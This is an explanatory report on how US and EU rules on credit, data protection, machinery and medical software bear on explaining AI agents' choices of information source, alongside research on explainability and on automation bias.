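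Banks face something close to a legal requirement to explain loan refusals faithfully. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with strong credit and a steady job because it couldn't determine whether his income would continue. The bank asked if it could give "insufficient income" as the reason, and the answer was no, because his current income was sufficient. A more accurate reason would be that the bank was unable to determine the continuation or stability of his income.

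The lender in the example could truthfully give the same reason without the applicant learning that the agent had read about the wrong company. The regulation requires the lender to state the factor that led to the refusal, but not where the information came from or why the agent chose that source. An accurate reason would still tell her what to dispute, and she could send proof of her employment.

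The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed lenders whose algorithms are too complex to yield specific reasons. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but Regulation B's requirement to give specific reasons remained, and ABA Banking Journal still treated it as applicable in July 2026. The CFPB has since amended other parts of the regulation. According to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026), the amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and mainly narrow the rules on discrimination, and two organisations challenged them in court in October.

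### European rights to an explanation

One of two relevant European Union laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer makes a significant decision about them without real human involvement. The EU's highest court explained what this means in a case where an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

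In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer could understand which of her data it had used and how. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the customer can see.

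In the loan example, this right would be more useful than the US notice. An explanation of which data the lender used, and how, should show that it relied on news about the applicant's supposed employer. The agent's own account would be a poor basis for this explanation. A better basis would be the record of what the agent read, together with reruns in which the lender changes one fact about the applicant. Such reruns fit well with the court's suggestion about different data. The lender should run them rather than ask the model what would have happened, because models' predictions of how large a change would reverse their decisions are often wrong.

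In 2026, a draft compromise among member states no longer contained a proposal to weaken the GDPR's protection against automated decisions, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

The second law is the European Union's AI Act. Under *Article 86*, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it made using the output of certain high-risk AI systems if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where no other EU law provides it, so the GDPR may take precedence in many credit cases.

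Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses covered by Article 86, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. People probably can't rely on the right until then, because no systems will be classified as high-risk for those uses. Courts could disagree, since the amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself. Systems already on the market by December 2027 will generally stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

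Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from a trade association for leasing companies, confirms that systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons are high-risk. An agent that assesses an individual loan applicant would therefore be covered, but the bank's assistant would not be on this ground, because Norvane is a company.

### A pump and yesterday's reading

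In a factory, a maintenance agent might choose between a live sensor feed, a database of past readings, the maintenance log and the manufacturer's manuals. Suppose a technician asks whether a pump is safe to restart. The agent reads the maintenance log, where yesterday's entry lists the vibration as normal, and replies that the pump is safe. But a bearing started to fail overnight. If the technician restarts the pump, it could break down, leak or injure someone.

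Before restarting the pump, the technician needs to know that the agent's answer is based on yesterday's log entry. The plant's engineers need to know why the agent chose the log over the sensor feed. The log's description may contain the word "safe", or the sensor feed may have timed out in an earlier step. After an accident, investigators would need to know both what the answer was based on and why the agent chose that source.

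Wrong instrument readings have contributed to disasters that involved no AI. In 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, causing an explosion that killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report found that the tower's level gauge had shown the liquid falling while it was rising, and that a separate high-level alarm had not sounded. An AI agent that relied on the same gauge would have repeated the error. Explaining why it chose the gauge would not have exposed the error, but comparing the reading with another measurement might have.

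Engineers deal with such risks through functional safety, which means ensuring that protective systems work when needed. For example, a separate controller may stop a pump when the pressure exceeds a limit, even if the control software or the operator has commanded it to keep running. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels of reliability for such protective functions. A function that acts only when needed must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 occasions to meet level 2, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 to meet level 3.

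Agents that pick the wrong tool in several percent of cases are far from these levels, so engineers have good reason to keep them out of protective functions. An independent shutdown system also reduces the need to explain the agent, because it limits the harm from a bad choice whatever the cause. But some bad choices may never trigger a shutdown, such as recommending the wrong inspection interval after reading an old manual.

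IEC 61508 also supports a version of the argument that process matters. It sets requirements for how engineers specify, write and check software, because design faults can survive testing. But it doesn't require an explanation of each decision the software makes.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, comes closer to such a duty. If a machine has a self-evolving control system that can operate with some autonomy, the system must be able to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of software that performs a safety function. The data must be kept for a year so that the authorities can request it to check that the machine complies. The regulation doesn't require anyone to interpret the model's hidden states. A maintenance assistant that only advises a technician would probably fall outside this requirement.

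The AI Act now leaves most of the rules for AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. The European Union's July amendments require the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, which include record-keeping, transparency to users and human oversight.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. A system used only for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control does not count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The pump assistant may fall outside the definition if it schedules routine inspections. Its maker would find that harder to argue if technicians rely on it to decide when a machine is safe to restart.

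There is little evidence about language-model agents in factories. Hapke and Cardozo's Kiji Inspector toolkit covers manufacturing and supply chains, among other areas, but a language model wrote the requests. There seem to be no public figures for how often deployed maintenance agents choose an outdated source, or how often an explanation has helped someone notice. The case for explaining agents' choices in manufacturing therefore rests mainly on older experience with bad data and on the possible harm.

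### A standard dose and an unread record

A hospital doctor asks an AI assistant what dose of a drug to give a patient. The assistant can read the patient's record, look up a clinical guideline or search the web. It looks up the guideline and returns the standard dose without opening the record, which shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. Because the kidneys clear this drug from the body, the standard dose could poison her.

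Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients need a lower dose because of their kidneys. An assistant that never opens patient records gets those 50 wrong and the other 950 right, so it scores 95%. A second assistant reads every record but makes occasional mistakes, spread evenly across the patients, and also scores 95%. It would get only about two or three of the 50 kidney patients wrong. The overall scores are the same, but the list of tools each assistant called shows whether it opened the records.

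Before prescribing, the doctor needs to know that the assistant didn't read the record. The hospital's safety team needs to know why it didn't, and whether the same thing happens with other drugs. If the patient is harmed, she will want to know what her doctor relied on.

Web search adds other risks. A page may be out of date, describe a product sold in another country or contain advice that no expert has reviewed. But a web page may also be the only source of a safety warning issued that morning, so a rule against web search would also carry risks.

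In the United States, the choice of source can affect whether the software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from that category. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient data, clinical studies or guidelines.
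- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on these conditions in 2022 and revised it in January 2026. For the last condition, the 2022 guidance recommends describing the software's logic or methods in plain language, along with the data behind them and the validation results. It also defines medical information as independently checked material, such as peer-reviewed studies and guidelines. An agent that bases a dose on an arbitrary web page might therefore not qualify for the exclusion, even if it usually opens the guideline.

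The fourth condition is about whether the professional can review the basis for the recommendation. A doctor can review a guideline passage and a kidney test result, but could do little with a list of features active in a hidden state. The FDA also regards urgent decisions as a poor fit for the exclusion, because the professional may not have time to review the basis. Software that falls outside the exclusion may need the FDA's authorisation, which depends largely on evidence that the software is safe and works.

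In the EU, AI systems in medical devices remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which apply to them from 2 August 2028. However, the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems on a separate list of uses. The list includes emergency triage and some insurance decisions, but not medical devices in general. A patient whose doctor followed a diagnostic device's recommendation may therefore not have this right.

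### The case for testing instead

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine should care more about whether a system works than about how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Some treatments supported by convincing theories have turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that careful testing is a better guide than explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete.

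Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make a more technical objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. One common explanation is a heat map, which highlights the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a model's diagnosis. The highlighted area may contain both signs of disease and irrelevant shapes. The doctor can't tell which the model used, and will tend to assume it used whatever she would have looked at. Ghassemi et al. conclude that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor or patient about an individual decision, and recommend thorough validation instead. They still see a use for explanations in finding faults and auditing systems as a whole.

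Labels for features inside an agent leave the reader to fill the same kind of gap. In the comparison of tools for reading hidden states, none improved predictions of a model's behaviour, which also supports Ghassemi and colleagues' argument.

London's analogy with drugs is weaker for agents because a drug keeps the composition it had in the trial, while an agent's tools, their descriptions and the documents they return can all change after testing. Rewording a description alone can change how often a model chooses a tool by a factor of ten. The developer would have to repeat the validation after each change. But rerunning a set of test cases takes hours, whereas a clinical trial can take years, so these changes are more a reason to test often than to explain the agent's choices.

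Testing can also miss rare failures. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent test cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes about 300 cases without a mistake to establish a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to establish one below 0.1%. The test cases must also resemble those the agent will meet in use. If they leave out patients with failing kidneys, adding more cases of other patients will reveal little about how the agent handles those with failing kidneys.

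An explanation can suggest which cases are missing from validation. If the log shows that the assistant doesn't open the record before recommending a dose, the developer knows to test it on patients whose records should change the dose. The readable pneumonia rules served the same purpose, because doctors could see that the one about asthma was dangerous. In such cases, explanation and validation support each other, as Ghassemi and colleagues acknowledge. But validation can't replace the reason owed to an individual. A borrower who is refused a loan gains little from learning that the lender's system is right 98% of the time if she suspects that her case is in the other 2%.

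### What explanations do to the people who check

Many rules rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, but people tend to trust automated advice too readily. Researchers call this automation bias, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to let their human overseers remain aware of it. Explanations might help, because a bad reason should make a bad recommendation easier to spot.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 US clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute breathing trouble and judged the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

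The researchers also showed the clinicians a model with a deliberate flaw, such as diagnosing pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. This lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When the model came with heat maps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two results could easily be chance. The heat maps contained evidence of the flaw, but most clinicians didn't benefit from it.

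Explanations can also make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions with help from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not these were correct. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with the help of a simple model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A list of internal features could overwhelm a busy employee in the same way.

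An explanation's effect on misplaced trust depends on whether it makes the AI's answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced misplaced trust when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much quicker to check. They made little difference when the answer was already easy to check or when the explanation was hard to follow.

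None of these studies concerned agents that choose tools, so applying them here takes some guesswork. They suggest showing overseers facts they can check instead of a persuasive reason. The doctor could see a line reading "Patient record: not opened", the technician could see the date of the vibration reading, and the bank's employee could see the source of each figure. These details come from the log, so they don't depend on the agent's own account. They also take only seconds to read, whereas a paragraph on why the guideline was appropriate could distract the doctor from the missing kidney test.

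### Which methods could meet which duties

The duties described above differ in who receives the explanation and what it has to cover:

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | Most suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit refusals | Applicant | The main reasons actually used | Explicit decision criteria, checked with reruns |
| GDPR | Person assessed | Which data the system used and how | Record of the data, plus reruns with changed data |
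| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Description of the procedure and record of the case |
| US decision-support exclusion | Health professional | The basis for the recommendation | Retrieved passages and patient data |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Authorities, on request | Data on safety-related decisions | Stored logs |

None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to explain a model's hidden states, and the people who receive the explanations could rarely use such an account. The GDPR case and the US credit rule come closest, since both require an explanation of what was actually applied or considered. If an agent weighs an application in free text and nobody has established what influenced its decision, the lender can't honestly meet that standard by giving a plausible reason.

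One solution is to give the agent less to decide. The lender could let the agent gather documents and have a simple scoring model with known factors make the decision. The reasons for a refusal would then come from the scoring model. The agent's choice of source would still affect what the scoring model receives, but the lender could find that in the log and check it against the documents.

If the agent makes the decision, rerunning it with changed inputs gives most organisations the strongest evidence available to them, because reruns work with closed models. However, reruns only test the inputs that are changed. A lender that varied only the applicant's income would never discover that news about another company had decided the case. Tracing the action through the record can suggest which inputs to vary and show which policy permitted the action, but a sensible explanation that fits the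 record doesn't prove what caused the action.

Methods that read hidden states serve a different purpose, which is to help an organisation find faults for its own benefit. A developer with an open-weight model might use a probe to flag missed calls, or steering to test an idea about why the agent ignores a database. These methods can identify features that accompany a choice without showing that they caused it, but vendors sometimes promise more. Hapke and Cardozo, for instance, claim that their toolkit "eliminates guesswork" about agents' choices. They also call decision explainability critical in regulated industries, though the rules above don't require such a toolkit. Before sending an applicant a reason based on a feature's label, a bank would need to show, by changing the feature or the input, that the feature had affected the refusal.
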